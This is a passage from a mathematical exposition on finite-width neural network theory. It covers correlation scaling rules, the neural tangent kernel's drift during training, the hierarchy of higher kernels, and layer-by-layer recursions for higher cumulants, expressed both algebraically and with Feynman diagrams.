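With one hidden layer, $\sigma(z)=z^2$ and $x=1$, the average product of four outputs is $3(9+96/n)$. The 9 comes from two different neurons, each contributing $\mathbb{E}[U^4]=3$. When both pairs of output weights belong to the same neuron, $\mathbb{E}[U^8]=105$ replaces the 9, and the difference is 96. For the kernel's rate of change, Aitken and Gur-Ari give $132/n$, but the correct value is $192/n$. The second derivative with respect to one $V$ and one $U$ contributes 60 in each of its two orders, and they counted only one order. The second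 derivative with respect to a single $U$ contributes the remaining 72. The error does not change the power of $n$.

Aitken and Gur-Ari point out that their theorem covers the Taylor series of tanh cut off at any finite order. This does not extend the theorem to tanh itself, because the series converges only for $|z|<\pi/2$, and a Gaussian preactivation of variance one falls outside this range in about 12 per cent of draws.

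### Has a general proof followed?

None of the later works that take up the rule proves it for deep networks with a general activation function, and the 2022 survey by Golikov and colleagues still treats it as a conjecture. The closest result is a theorem of Hanin for fully connected networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights and biases and a large class of activation functions, including tanh. For even $k$, the theorem bounds the connected correlation function of $k$ outputs by a constant times $n^{1-k/2}$. The same bound holds for derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, but the rule involves sums over derivatives with respect to the weights.

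*Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems* (2024) finds that correlations of weight derivatives in deep networks fall as powers of $1/\sqrt n$. Its argument is an induction over layers, labelled a "heuristic proof" in the paper. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagrams for linear networks to convolutional layers, skip connections and global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in an image.

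### Tests of the rule

Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the rule on networks with three hidden layers, widths from 128 to 8,192 and random inputs of dimension 4. They averaged over 1,000 draws of the weights at each width and fitted a power of n to the results. In the table, $k_{\mu\nu\rho}$ is the third derivative of f.

| Average of | Cluster sizes | Bound | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
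| $f\,f$ | 1, 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.003 | −0.02 |
| $f\,f\,f\,f$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| $g_\mu\,g_\mu$ | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $g_\mu\,g_\nu\,h_{\mu\nu}\,f$ | 3, 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| $g_\mu\,g_\nu\,g_\rho\,k_{\mu\nu\rho}$ | 4 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
| $g_\mu\,g_\nu\,h_{\mu\nu}\;g_\rho\,g_\tau\,h_{\rho\tau}$ | 3, 3 | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

Every entry satisfies the bound to within the error of the fit. The bound is tight except in the row with the third derivative, where the averages for linear and ReLU networks fall like $1/n^2$.

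The pairings explain this exception. In a linear network the third derivative must act on weights from three different matrices, because each path in f contains only one weight from each matrix. The three forced edges join the same vertex to three different partners, so all three pairings of the four vertices must appear among the matrices. The pairing must therefore change at least twice from layer to layer, and each change contributes a factor of $1/n$. With two hidden layers there are six such diagrams, the Möbius strips of the fourth moment. Each contributes $1/n^2$, so the total at x = 1 is $6/n^2$. The cluster rule does not account for this because it uses only the fact that the four vertices are connected.

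A curved activation function allows several derivatives to act on weights entering the same neuron. In one hidden layer, differentiating three times with respect to the same U gives a term with $\sigma'''$ of order $1/n$. For linear and ReLU neurons, $\sigma''$ and $\sigma'''$ are zero away from the kink, so these terms disappear. Aitken and Gur-Ari found the same division between curved and piecewise linear functions among six activations. The fitted exponent was −0.99 for tanh and −1.01 for both the sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. It was −2.03 for linear networks, −2.00 for ReLU and −2.01 for the hard sigmoid, which consists of three straight pieces.

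Littwin, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks*, generalised this for piecewise linear activation functions. They showed that the r-th derivative of the output, contracted with r gradients, is of order $n^{1-r}$. For odd r, the cluster rule gives only the weaker bound $n^{(1-r)/2}$. They describe their result as partially settling the conjecture.

### The test with weights of plus or minus one

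Dyer and Gur-Ari repeated the test with each weight set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Most of the fitted exponents barely changed, but the third-derivative exponent for tanh went from −0.98 to −2.02. They did not comment on the difference.

One hidden layer gives no reason to expect it. With x = 1 and weights of ±1, every neuron contributes the same amount, and the average is exactly

$$\frac1n\big(\sigma'''\sigma'^3+3\,\sigma\sigma'^2\sigma''\big)\Big|_{z=1}\approx-\frac{0.21}{n}.$$

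In a deep network, sums over many weights make the preactivations after the first layer nearly Gaussian whatever the weight distribution, so most of the terms of order $1/n$ should be the same as with Gaussian weights. An exponent of −2 would require all the terms of order $1/n$ to cancel. A mistake in the table is more likely. Its last row repeats the three exponents of the Gaussian table to the second decimal, which independent draws would rarely produce. Either way, −2.02 satisfies the bound.

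### From averages to single networks

Training uses one draw of the weights, so the spread around the average matters too. Dyer and Gur-Ari showed that if the rule holds, a product with exponent $s$ has a variance of order at most $n^{2s}$. For the kernel this bound is of order 1, which is too weak to show that the kernel converges to a fixed value as the width grows. They therefore proved separately, for linear networks, that its variance is of order $1/n$.

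Aitken and Gur-Ari tightened the general bound on the variance to $n^{2s-1}$ if all clusters are even. The variance contains only diagrams that connect the two copies of the product, and connecting two clusters reduces a diagram by a factor of n if they are even but not if they are odd. In their simulations with tanh, the variance fell with exponent −0.995 for the kernel and −3.05 for the third-derivative product, close to the −1 and −3 of the sharper bound.

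The rule also relates the kernel to the curvature of the loss. For squared error, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is $A + B$, where $A$ is a sum of products of two gradients and $B$ is a sum of second derivatives of $f$, each multiplied by an error. The traces of powers of $A$ equal the traces of powers of the kernel matrix on the training set. The average moments of the curvature and of the kernel therefore agree up to corrections of order $1/n$, except for two terms containing $B$. The trace of $B^2$ is of order 1 because its clusters are one pair and two single points, which gives the exponent $1+1-2=0$. The trace of $B$ is zero for linear and ReLU networks but of order 1 for curved activation functions such as tanh. $B$ vanishes as the training error goes to zero.

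### The chain of higher kernels

Under gradient flow, the kernel determines how the output moves. Another function of the same kind determines how the kernel moves, and so on without end. Let $O_1=f$, and define each further function by

$$O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x)=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,\partial_\mu O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s),$$

where $\partial_\mu$ is the derivative with respect to the parameter $\theta_\mu$. Then $O_2$ is the kernel Θ. With squared error, gradient flow changes each parameter at the rate $-\sum_x g_\mu(x)(f(x)-y)$, where the sum runs over the training set. The chain rule then gives, for every s,

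$$\frac{dO_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)}{dt}=-\sum_{x}O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x)\,\big(f(x)-y\big).$$

*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) independently derived the same chain. One motive was that convolutional networks outperform their infinite-width kernels by 5 to 6 per cent in accuracy, a gap the paper attributes to the kernel changing during training.

The chain is useful because its later members shrink as the width $n$ grows. Each term of $O_s$ is a product of $s$ derivatives of $f$ in a single cluster. For even $s$, the rule gives an average of order $n^{1-s/2}$. For odd $s$, the average is zero, and applying the rule to $O_s^2$ gives a typical size of order $n^{(1-s)/2}$.

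| Function | $f$ | $\Theta$ | $O_3$ | $O_4$ | $O_5$ | $O_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | $1$ | $1$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^2$ |

$O_4$ is constant in time up to corrections of order $1/n^2$, because $O_5$ is of that order. To work to order $1/n$, we can therefore keep the equations for f, Θ and $O_3$, hold $O_4$ at its initial value and drop the remaining equations. We cannot also hold $O_3$ constant, because $O_3$ and its rate of change are both of order $1/n$.

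These sizes hold at the start of training. Dyer and Gur-Ari extend them to later times by showing that time derivatives never raise the exponent. Each time derivative adds points and lines to the cluster graph. A new single point adds ½ to both $n_o/2$ and $m/2$, which cancel in the exponent. A new line between two odd clusters merges them into one even cluster, which also leaves the exponent unchanged. A new line between an even cluster and any other cluster lowers the exponent by one.

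All time derivatives of the kernel at t = 0 are therefore at most of order $1/n$ on average. Extending this result to a fixed later time requires the kernel to have a convergent power series in t, and the large-width limit to commute with that series. Dyer and Gur-Ari assume both, but consider the assumption doubtful for ReLU, whose kink interferes with repeated differentiation.

### The drift of the kernel at order 1/n

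At infinite width the errors on the training set decay as $\Delta(t)=e^{-\Theta_0t}(f_0-y)$, where $\Theta_0$ is the initial kernel matrix. Inserting this into the shortened chain and integrating twice gives

$$\begin{aligned}\Theta_t(x_1,x_2)=\Theta_0(x_1,x_2)&-\int_0^t\!dt'\sum_xO_3(x_1,x_2,x)\,\Delta(x;t')\\&+\int_0^t\!dt'\!\int_0^{t'}\!dt''\sum_{x,x'}O_4(x_1,x_2,x,x')\,\Delta(x;t')\,\Delta(x';t''),\end{aligned}$$

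up to order $1/n^2$, with $O_3$ and $O_4$ taken at the start of training. Everything on the right is a function of the initial weights and the data.

The integrals are elementary. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Theta_0$, and let $\Delta_i$, $O_{3,i}$ and $O_{4,ij}$ be the components of the initial errors, $O_3$ and $O_4$ along the eigenvectors. As t grows, the drift approaches the constant

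$$-\sum_i\frac{O_{3,i}\,\Delta_i}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i,j}\frac{O_{4,ij}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j}{\lambda_i(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)} .$$

The kernel therefore stops changing once the network fits the data, and the last part of training again follows a fixed kernel, which differs from the initial one by an amount of order $1/n$.

The linear network with one hidden layer allows an exact check. Train it on the single example x = 1 with target y. Differentiation gives $O_3=4f/n$, $O_4=4\Theta/n$ and $O_5=16f/n^2$, in agreement with the sizes above. The formula predicts a total drift of

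$$-\frac{4f_0(f_0-y)}{n\Theta_0}+\frac{2(f_0-y)^2}{n\Theta_0}=\frac{2\,(y^2-f_0^2)}{n\,\Theta_0}.$$

In this network $\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ stays exactly constant during training, so the final kernel is $\sqrt{\Theta_0^2+4(y^2-f_0^2)/n}$. Expanding the root to first order in $1/n$ gives the same drift. For $n=100$, $\Theta_0=2$, $f_0=0.5$ and $y=3$, the first-order formula gives a final kernel of 2.0875, and the exact value is 2.0857. The kernel grows here because the target is larger than the initial output, and it would shrink if the target were zero.

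Substituting the drift into the equation for f gives the order $1/n$ correction to the output. Training in finite steps adds terms with higher powers of the learning rate η. At order $1/n$, these are an $\eta^2$ term containing the second derivative of f and an $\eta^3$ term containing the third. The $\eta^3$ term is the product whose bound is loose, so for linear and ReLU networks it is of order $1/n^2$.

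### Tests of the drift on image data

Dyer and Gur-Ari trained networks to distinguish two classes of MNIST handwritten digits. In one experiment they used 1,000 images per class and 1,024 steps at learning rate 1.0, and averaged over 100 initialisations at each width $n$. The mean change in a kernel entry fell like $1/n$ for several activation functions. Jacot and colleagues had earlier proved only that the change falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$.

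The other experiment tested the formula itself on single training runs, with 10 images per class, learning rate 0.1 and smooth activation functions. The predicted curves for one output and one kernel entry matched training closely at large widths and reasonably well at modest ones. The tasks were small, and all the networks reached perfect training accuracy.

Two results control the drift without assuming a convergent power series in time. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* bounds the higher kernels directly during training, which proves that the kernel of a deep fully connected network changes at a rate of order $1/n$. As a corollary, gradient descent brings the training error to zero exponentially if the width is at least of the order of the cube of the number of training examples. For one hidden layer, Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent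 Kernel Theory*, proved a convergence theorem of this kind, including the bound on the drift, in the proof assistant Lean. It applies to tanh networks with frozen biases, weights that start at ±1 in pairs and a width above an explicit threshold. With high probability, the sum of squared errors at time $t$ is at most $|y|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the data. A large enough width prevents the drift from reducing the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to zero.

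### Expanding in training time instead of width

The chain of kernels treats weight movement as a small correction, so it cannot describe networks whose kernel changes by an order-one amount. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* instead expands the average loss in powers of the training time t, and only then lets the model size grow.

The model is a sum of H products, each with ν factors, which must reproduce a tensor with p entries along each side. For ν = 2, this means learning a p-by-p matrix with a linear network that has one hidden layer of width H. The diagrams for the loss again have indices as nodes and weights as edges. A time derivative merges two diagrams by removing an edge from each and joining the loose ends. Like the forced edge, this merging happens because summed derivatives set indices equal. At t = 0, Wick's theorem pairs the remaining edges, and the number of nodes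 left after pairing gives the powers of p and H.

Every coefficient of the series in t is then a polynomial in p, H and the variance of the initial weights. The way these three quantities scale together determines which terms dominate as the model grows. One scaling gives the fixed-kernel regime, and another gives the mean-field regime, in which the weights move substantially. A third, with large initial weights, gives a regime in which the model mostly unlearns its initial output. In several cases the paper sums the dominant terms to all orders in t by turning the series into a solvable partial differential equation. For learning the identity matrix with a symmetric model, this gives the loss curve for any joint growth of p and H.

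The expansion in width gives the whole time course at each order, but only when the weights barely move. The expansion in time has no such restriction, but its series may not converge, and the explicit solutions cover only a few models and targets. For a four-index tensor, the solution holds only if training increases the loss.

### What the rule leaves undetermined

The rule gives powers of the width but never the coefficients in front of them. For the kernel's rate of change, one hidden layer is simple enough to calculate the coefficient. At x = 1, with Gaussian weights of variance one before the scaling by $n^{-1/2}$,

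$$\sum_{\mu,\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[g_\mu\,g_\nu\,h_{\mu\nu}\,f\big]=\frac1n\Big(2\big\langle\sigma^2\sigma'^2\big\rangle+3\big\langle\sigma\,\sigma'^2\sigma''\big\rangle\Big),$$

where the brackets average over a standard Gaussian preactivation. The result is $2/n$ for a linear network, $1/n$ for ReLU and about $-0.14/n$ for tanh. All three have the exponent −1, but the sign for tanh is the opposite of the other two. The first training step, which on average pulls the output towards zero, therefore shrinks the kernel in linear and ReLU networks. In the tanh network the kernel grows slightly, because smaller incoming weights move the neurons towards the steep middle of the curve.

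Depth also affects the coefficient. For ReLU with $C_W=2$ and small $L/n$, the pairing count that gave the kernel's mean change in its first training step gives about $\tfrac23L(L+1)(L+2)K^2/n$ for this average. That is $4K^2/n$ with one hidden layer and $880K^2/n$ with ten. The rule gives $1/n$ for both, so it does not determine how wide a ten-layer network must be for the drift to be small. Guillen and colleagues use diagrams whose rules include the coefficients, based on a recursion that computes each layer's averages from those of the layer before.

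## General activation functions: a recursion from layer to layer

For linear networks, and for ReLU networks at a single input, counting pairings or collisions gives the coefficients that the cluster rule does not determine. Tanh networks require another method, which computes the leading coefficients one layer at a time and works for almost any activation function.

### Why pairing the weights is not enough

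Wick's theorem can average an output directly only if the output is a polynomial in the weights, and the Taylor series of tanh cannot stand in for one, because it diverges for large preactivations. GELU looks more promising. It is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to z times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below z, and its Taylor series converges for every z. If z is Gaussian with variance K, the average of GELU is

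$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+K)}}.$$

Applying Wick's theorem to each term of the Taylor series gives the expansion of this formula in powers of K. This expansion diverges for K above 1, so the sum over pairings does not converge to the average, even though the average is finite.

For a general activation function, we can apply Wick's theorem to the preactivations of one layer instead of to all the weights. If we fix layer ℓ, the preactivations of layer ℓ+1 at one input are independent Gaussian variables with a shared variance $S_{\ell+1}$, which is $C_b$ plus $C_W$ times the average of $\sigma(z_j)^2$ over the neurons of layer ℓ. This is exact at any width, and we don't have to expand σ, because it enters only through S. With several inputs, S becomes a matrix whose entry for inputs x and x′ contains $\sigma(z_j(x))\,\sigma(z_j(x'))$ in place of the square. We then average over S. Since S is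 itself an average over n neurons, it typically differs from its mean by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and we can expand in that small deviation.

In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, Yaida (2019) used this structure to derive recursions for the leading finite-width corrections at any set of inputs. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended the method to gradients, the NTK and training in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. Both works use a physicist's level of rigour, and Hanin later proved the recursions for preactivations.

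### The four-point function at one input

Let $V_\ell$ be one third of the connected fourth moment of a preactivation in layer ℓ. As before, $V_{\ell+1}$ is the variance of $S_{\ell+1}$. The first-layer preactivations are exactly Gaussian, so $V_1=0$.

Now condition on $S_\ell$. The n neurons of layer ℓ are then independent Gaussian variables with variance $S_\ell$, and $S_{\ell+1}$ is an average of n independent terms. Its conditional mean is $m(S_\ell)$ and its conditional variance is $v(S_\ell)/n$, where

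$$m(S)=C_b+C_W\langle\sigma^2\rangle_S,\qquad v(S)=C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\sigma^2),$$

and the subscript S means that z is Gaussian with variance S. The total variance is the average of the conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean:

$$V_{\ell+1}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[v(S_\ell)]}{n}+\mathrm{Var}\big[m(S_\ell)\big].$$

Nothing so far is approximate. Next, split $S_\ell$ into its mean G and a fluctuation Δ, so that $m(S_\ell)=m(G)+m'(G)\Delta+\dots$ To leading order, the variance of $m(S_\ell)$ is $m'(G)^2$ times the variance of Δ, which is $V_\ell$. The mean G differs from the infinite-width kernel $K_\ell$ only at order $1/n$, so we may put $K_\ell$ in its place. The result is

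$$V_{\ell+1}=\frac{C_W^2}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{K_\ell}(\sigma^2)+\chi_\ell^2\,V_\ell+O(n^{-2}),\qquad \chi_\ell=m'(K_\ell)=\frac{C_W}{2}\big\langle(\sigma^2)''\big\rangle_{K_\ell}.$$

The factor $\chi_\ell$ is the susceptibility, because the infinite-width kernel obeys $K_{\ell+1}=m(K_\ell)$. The last equality holds because, for a centred Gaussian variable, the derivative of a function's average with respect to the variance is half the average of the function's second derivative. At every layer, the finite number of neurons adds new noise to the shared variance, and the susceptibility sets how much of the noise from earlier layers is passed on.

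The same expansion works for any reasonable function h of a preactivation z in layer ℓ. Bahri and colleagues derive it with Fourier transforms:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(z)]=\langle h\rangle_{G}+\frac{V_\ell}{8}\,\big\langle h''''\big\rangle_{K_\ell}+O(n^{-2}).$$

For $h=z^4$ the fourth derivative is 24 and the correction is $3V_\ell$, as it should be. Computing every term up to $n^{-q}$ requires the first $2q$ moments of Δ, because the $k$-th moment is of order $n^{-\lceil k/2\rceil}$.

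### Solutions at criticality

Dividing V by the square of the kernel gives the relative variance of S. This ratio, $V/K^2$, is also the excess of the fourth moment over its Gaussian value, as a fraction of that value.

| Activation | $C_W$ | New noise per layer, $C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)/K^2$ | Susceptibility $\chi_\ell$ | $V/K^2$ at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 1 | $2L/n$ |
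| ReLU | 2 | 5 | 1 | $5L/n$ |
| tanh | 1 | about 2 | about $1-2/\ell$ | about $2L/(3n)$ |

In the linear and ReLU networks, the noise adds up from layer to layer to first order in $1/n$. The totals are $2L/n$ and $5L/n$, the first-order terms of the exact results $(1+2/n)^L-1$ and $(1+5/n)^L-1$. If the widths differ, the sum of their reciprocals replaces $L/n$ in these totals.

For tanh, Bahri and colleagues leave the solution as an exercise. The signal shrinks with depth, so only small z matters, and $\tanh^2z\approx z^2-\tfrac23z^4$. Averaging gives $m(K)\approx K-2K^2$. This makes $K_\ell$ fall like $1/(2\ell)$, and the susceptibility is $1-4K_\ell=1-2/\ell$. The new noise is $2K_\ell^2/n=1/(2\ell^2n)$, so

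$$V_{\ell+1}\approx\frac{1}{2\ell^2n}+\Big(1-\frac4\ell\Big)V_\ell .$$

Trying $V_\ell=a/(\ell n)$ gives $-a=\tfrac12-4a$, so $a=\tfrac16$. Dividing by $K_\ell^2=1/(4\ell^2)$ gives $2\ell/(3n)$.

Each layer of a tanh network adds as much new noise as a layer of a linear network, but the total is only a third as large because tanh flattens out. A draw with above-average S loses more of its signal in the next layer than one with below-average S, so their values of S move closer together.

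The large-depth formula for tanh, $V/K^2 \approx 2L/(3n)$, is also a good approximation in shallow networks. Iterating the recursion numerically from $K_1=1$ gives $V/K^2$ of 0.63/n, 1.21/n and 1.81/n after one, two and three hidden layers, while the formula gives 0.67/n, 1.33/n and 2/n. For a ten-layer network of width 100, the formula puts the fourth moment about 7 per cent above its Gaussian value, compared with a first-order excess of 20 per cent for the linear network and 50 per cent for ReLU.

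The average of S also has a correction. Expanding $\mathbb{E}[m(S_\ell)]$ to second order shows that the correction $\delta_\ell$ to the mean variance obeys

$$\delta_{\ell+1}=\chi_\ell\,\delta_\ell+\tfrac12m''(K_\ell)\,V_\ell .$$

For linear and ReLU networks, $m$ is a straight line and $\delta$ stays at zero, so the infinite-width mean square is exact at every width. For tanh, $m''\approx-4$ and the solution is $\delta\approx-1/(6n)$, or $-L/(3n)$ as a fraction of the kernel. The mean square output of a finite tanh network is therefore slightly smaller than the infinite-width theory predicts.

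### A test on sampled networks

A corrected average for every function h amounts to a corrected probability density. For one output at one input, with $u=z/\sqrt K$ and no correction to the mean variance, the density is the Gaussian one multiplied by

$$1+\frac{V}{8K^2}\,\big(u^4-6u^2+3\big).$$

With $V/K^2=0.25$, the density is 9 per cent higher than the Gaussian at zero, 16 per cent lower at two standard deviations and nearly twice as high at three. Yaida instead writes the density as the exponential of a quartic polynomial. The quartic term is positive, so the exponential grows without bound at large z and makes sense only when expanded to first order.

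To test the prediction, Yaida fed one image of a handwritten digit to networks with two hidden layers, of widths n and 2n, and recorded the output for a million draws of the weights at each n. The predicted density followed the sampled one down to a width n of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. By the formulas above, $V/K^2$ at these widths is 0.3 for the linear networks and 0.25 for the ReLU networks, so the prediction fails at nearly the same distance from a Gaussian in both.

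Yaida also used the corrected distribution as a prior for Bayesian prediction, conditioning it on the training data. With a quadratic activation, one hidden layer and few training images, accuracy on 10,000 test digits was highest at a finite width. For deep linear networks, the order-$1/n$ correction to the mean prediction vanishes.

### Cumulants of every order

The conditional Gaussian structure also explains Hanin's bound, which puts the connected function (cumulant) of 2k preactivations at order $n^{1-k}$ or less at fixed depth. The proof uses the fact that the preactivations are Gaussian once S is fixed, so their 2k-th cumulant is a finite sum of k-th cumulants of entries of S. If the neurons of the layer below were independent, S would be an average of n independent terms. Cumulants of independent variables add, and dividing a variable by n divides its k-th cumulant by $n^k$, so the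 k-th cumulant of S would be of order $n\cdot n^{-k}=n^{1-k}$. The neurons are not independent, but Hanin shows that their correlations are too weak to change this power.

The theorem assumes that some derivative of σ exists almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. It also requires either that σ is smooth or that the infinite-width covariance matrix is strictly positive definite. ReLU is not smooth, so it needs the second condition. In a ReLU network without biases, the preactivation at the input 2x is twice the one at x, so the covariance matrix for that pair of inputs is degenerate and the theorem does not apply to it.

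Hanin also proves that the cumulants form a hierarchy. To leading order, the 2k-th cumulant in one layer depends only on cumulants of order 2k or lower in the layer before. The next member after V is $U_\ell$, one fifteenth of the connected sixth moment, and $U_{\ell+1}$ is the third cumulant of $S_{\ell+1}$. Conditioning on $S_\ell$ as before gives

$$U_{\ell+1}=\frac{C_W^3}{n^2}\Big\langle\big(\sigma^2-\langle\sigma^2\rangle\big)^3\Big\rangle+\frac3n\,\chi_\ell\,v'\,V_\ell+3\chi_\ell^2\,m''\,V_\ell^2+\chi_\ell^3\,U_\ell+O(n^{-3}),$$

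with the averages and derivatives taken at $K_\ell$. For a linear network with K = 1, the four terms are $8/n^2$, $12V_\ell/n$, zero and $U_\ell$. Since $V_\ell=2(\ell-1)/n$, adding up L layers gives $(12L^2-4L)/n^2$, exactly the leading term that the count of pairings gave.

Linear networks cannot test the term with $m''$. Hanin's article prints that term with a factor of −3/2 instead of 3. For tanh, the recursion above gives $U/K^3\approx\tfrac{16}{15}(L/n)^2$, and the printed factor would raise the coefficient to 28/15. The power of L/n is the same either way. (The introduction of the article gives the growth of the 2k-th cumulant at criticality as $(L/n)^{k/2-1}$, but the exponent should be $k-1$, as the cases k = 2 and k = 3 show.)

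### The same recursion as diagrams

The algebra becomes long with several inputs or higher cumulants. Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, turned it into Feynman diagrams. Each diagram covers a single step from layer ℓ to layer ℓ+1, and its lines stand for preactivations, whereas the edges in Dyer and Gur-Ari's diagrams are pairs of weights from the whole network.

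The basic vertex joins two solid lines to one wavy line. The solid lines are the preactivations of the same neuron of layer ℓ+1 at two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The wavy line stands for one neuron j of layer ℓ and contributes the fluctuation

$$\Delta_j(1,2)=\sigma(z_j(x_1))\,\sigma(z_j(x_2))-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z_j(x_1))\,\sigma(z_j(x_2))\big].$$

The vertex contributes a factor of $C_W/n$ and a sum over $j$. A round blob attached to wavy lines denotes the ensemble average of what those lines represent. Because Δ has mean zero, a blob attached to a single wavy line vanishes, which removes many diagrams.

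The connected four-point function is the covariance of two entries of S, so its diagram has two vertices. Neurons $j_1$ and $j_2$ sit below them, and one blob joins the wavy lines. Let $V_{\ell}(12;34)$ be the covariance between the entries of $S_\ell$ for inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4). There are two cases.

If $j_1=j_2$, the sum over neurons has $n$ terms, each with two factors of $C_W/n$. The blob is an average over one neuron, and this average is Gaussian at leading order, so the diagram equals $C_W^2\langle\Delta(1,2)\Delta(3,4)\rangle/n$.

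If $j_1\neq j_2$, there are about $n^2$ choices, which cancel the two factors of $1/n$. But different neurons are independent at infinite width, where the average of the product would be zero, so a nonzero average requires the four-point function of layer $\ell$, which is of order $1/n$. In the diagram, a smaller blob for $V_\ell$ sits in the middle, with two solid lines running to the blob of neuron $j_1$ and two to that of neuron $j_2$. Exchanging the two lines to either neuron's blob gives the same diagram, so summing over all labels counts everything 2 × 2 = 4 times, and the symmetry factor of 1/4 corrects for this.

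Adding the two diagrams gives the recursion at any four inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}V_{\ell+1}(12;34)=\;&\frac{C_W^2}{n}\big\langle\Delta(1,2)\,\Delta(3,4)\big\rangle\\&+\frac{C_W^2}{4}\sum_{a,b}\sum_{c,d}V_\ell(ab;cd)\,\big\langle\partial_a\partial_b[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]\big\rangle\,\big\langle\partial_c\partial_d[\sigma(z_3)\sigma(z_4)]\big\rangle .\end{aligned}$$

Here $z_a$ is the preactivation at input a, $\partial_a$ is the derivative with respect to it, a and b run over inputs 1 and 2, and c and d run over inputs 3 and 4. The averages use the infinite-width kernel of layer ℓ, and the formula leaves out terms of order $1/n^2$. If all four inputs coincide, the two derivative factors become $\langle(\sigma^2)''\rangle^2$, and with the prefactor $C_W^2/4$ they give the $\chi^2$ in $\chi^2V$. Integration by parts turns this recursion into Yaida's, which has products with preactivations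 and inverse kernels in place of the derivatives. The version with derivatives is easier to use when two inputs are proportional, because the kernel matrix then has no inverse.

As an example, take a ReLU network without biases, $C_W=2$, and two perpendicular inputs that each have kernel K. Their preactivations in the first layer are independent. The variance of the off-diagonal entry of $S_2$ is then

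$$V_2(12;12)=\frac4n\Big[\frac{K^2}{4}-\Big(\frac{K}{2\pi}\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(1-\frac1{\pi^2}\Big)\frac{K^2}{n}\approx0.90\,\frac{K^2}{n},$$

compared with $5K^2/n$ for a diagonal entry. The two diagonal entries have covariance zero at this stage, so in a network with one hidden layer an unusually large variance S at one of these inputs does not make a large one at the other more likely. The outputs themselves are still correlated, because the off-diagonal entry has mean $K/\pi$. The coin-flip argument for ReLU could not reach such quantities, because it covers only one input.

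Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. Each vertex contributes a factor of $1/n$, each distinct neuron in the layer below a factor of $n$, and each smaller blob with $2k$ lines a factor of $n^{1-k}$. The six-point function needs four kinds of diagram, which correspond to the four terms of the recursion for $U$, and the eight-point function needs ten. Banta and colleagues also calculated both functions with Hanin's algebraic method and got the same answers, after correcting errors in an earlier version of Hanin's article. If two of the lines attached to a blob pair up with each other, the diagram is a correction to the variance that a simpler diagram already contains, so including both would count it twice. To avoid this, Banta and colleagues define a special blob in which every solid line has to attach to a wavy one.

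### Ghosts

The recursion needs only the distribution of one layer's preactivations given those of the layer before. Banta and colleagues write a single probability density for all the preactivations in the network, in the style of field theory, as $e^{-\mathcal S}$, where $\mathcal S$ is called the action. This introduces an awkward factor.

At one input, the density of the n neurons of a layer, given the layer below, is

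$$(2\pi S)^{-n/2}\exp\Big(-\frac1{2S}\sum_{i=1}^nz_i^2\Big).$$

The factor in front of the exponential, a constant that one can ignore in most Gaussian calculations, here depends on the neurons of the layer below through $S$. If we dropped it, integrating over the upper layer would multiply the probability of each state of the lower layer by $(2\pi S)^{n/2}$. At width $n=100$, a state with $S$ one per cent above average would count $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ times as much as a state with average $S$. The upper layer would then change the statistics of the lower one, which cannot happen in a network whose signals run only upwards.

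The factor in front cancels this influence exactly, but it is a power of S (with several inputs, a power of a determinant), and diagrams are built from terms in an exponent. Particle physicists usually handle this by writing the determinant as an integral over extra anticommuting variables, whose product changes sign when two of them are swapped. They call these variables ghosts because they do not correspond to any particle. Banta and colleagues add n/2 pairs of ghosts to a layer of n neurons. A closed loop of neurons then contributes ½ for each neuron, and a closed loop of ghosts contributes −1 for each pair, so the two cancel.

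The ghosts don't change any prediction, because they only restore a factor that was already in the density. They help in counting powers of $n$. Without them in a layer's action, some diagrams acquire terms proportional to the ratio of one layer's width to the next layer's, which are not small when the widths are equal. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* does not use ghosts, so it avoids these terms by keeping only a few neurons of a layer and averaging over the rest, or by making each layer much wider than the last. With ghosts, every interaction in the action is of order $1/n$ or smaller.

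### One condition for every correlation function

Criticality, as introduced earlier, concerns the infinite-width kernel, which describes the average over draws. A network that behaves well on average can still vary greatly between draws, so we also want the higher correlation functions not to grow exponentially. Two adjustable numbers, $C_W$ and $C_b$, seem far too few to ensure this, since there are infinitely many correlation functions, each with its own set of inputs.

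The diagrams show why the two numbers can suffice. Suppose the covariance in layer ℓ changes slightly. The resulting change in layer ℓ+1 is the old change multiplied by

$$\chi(12;ab)=\frac{C_W}{2}\,\big\langle\partial_a\partial_b[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]\big\rangle,$$

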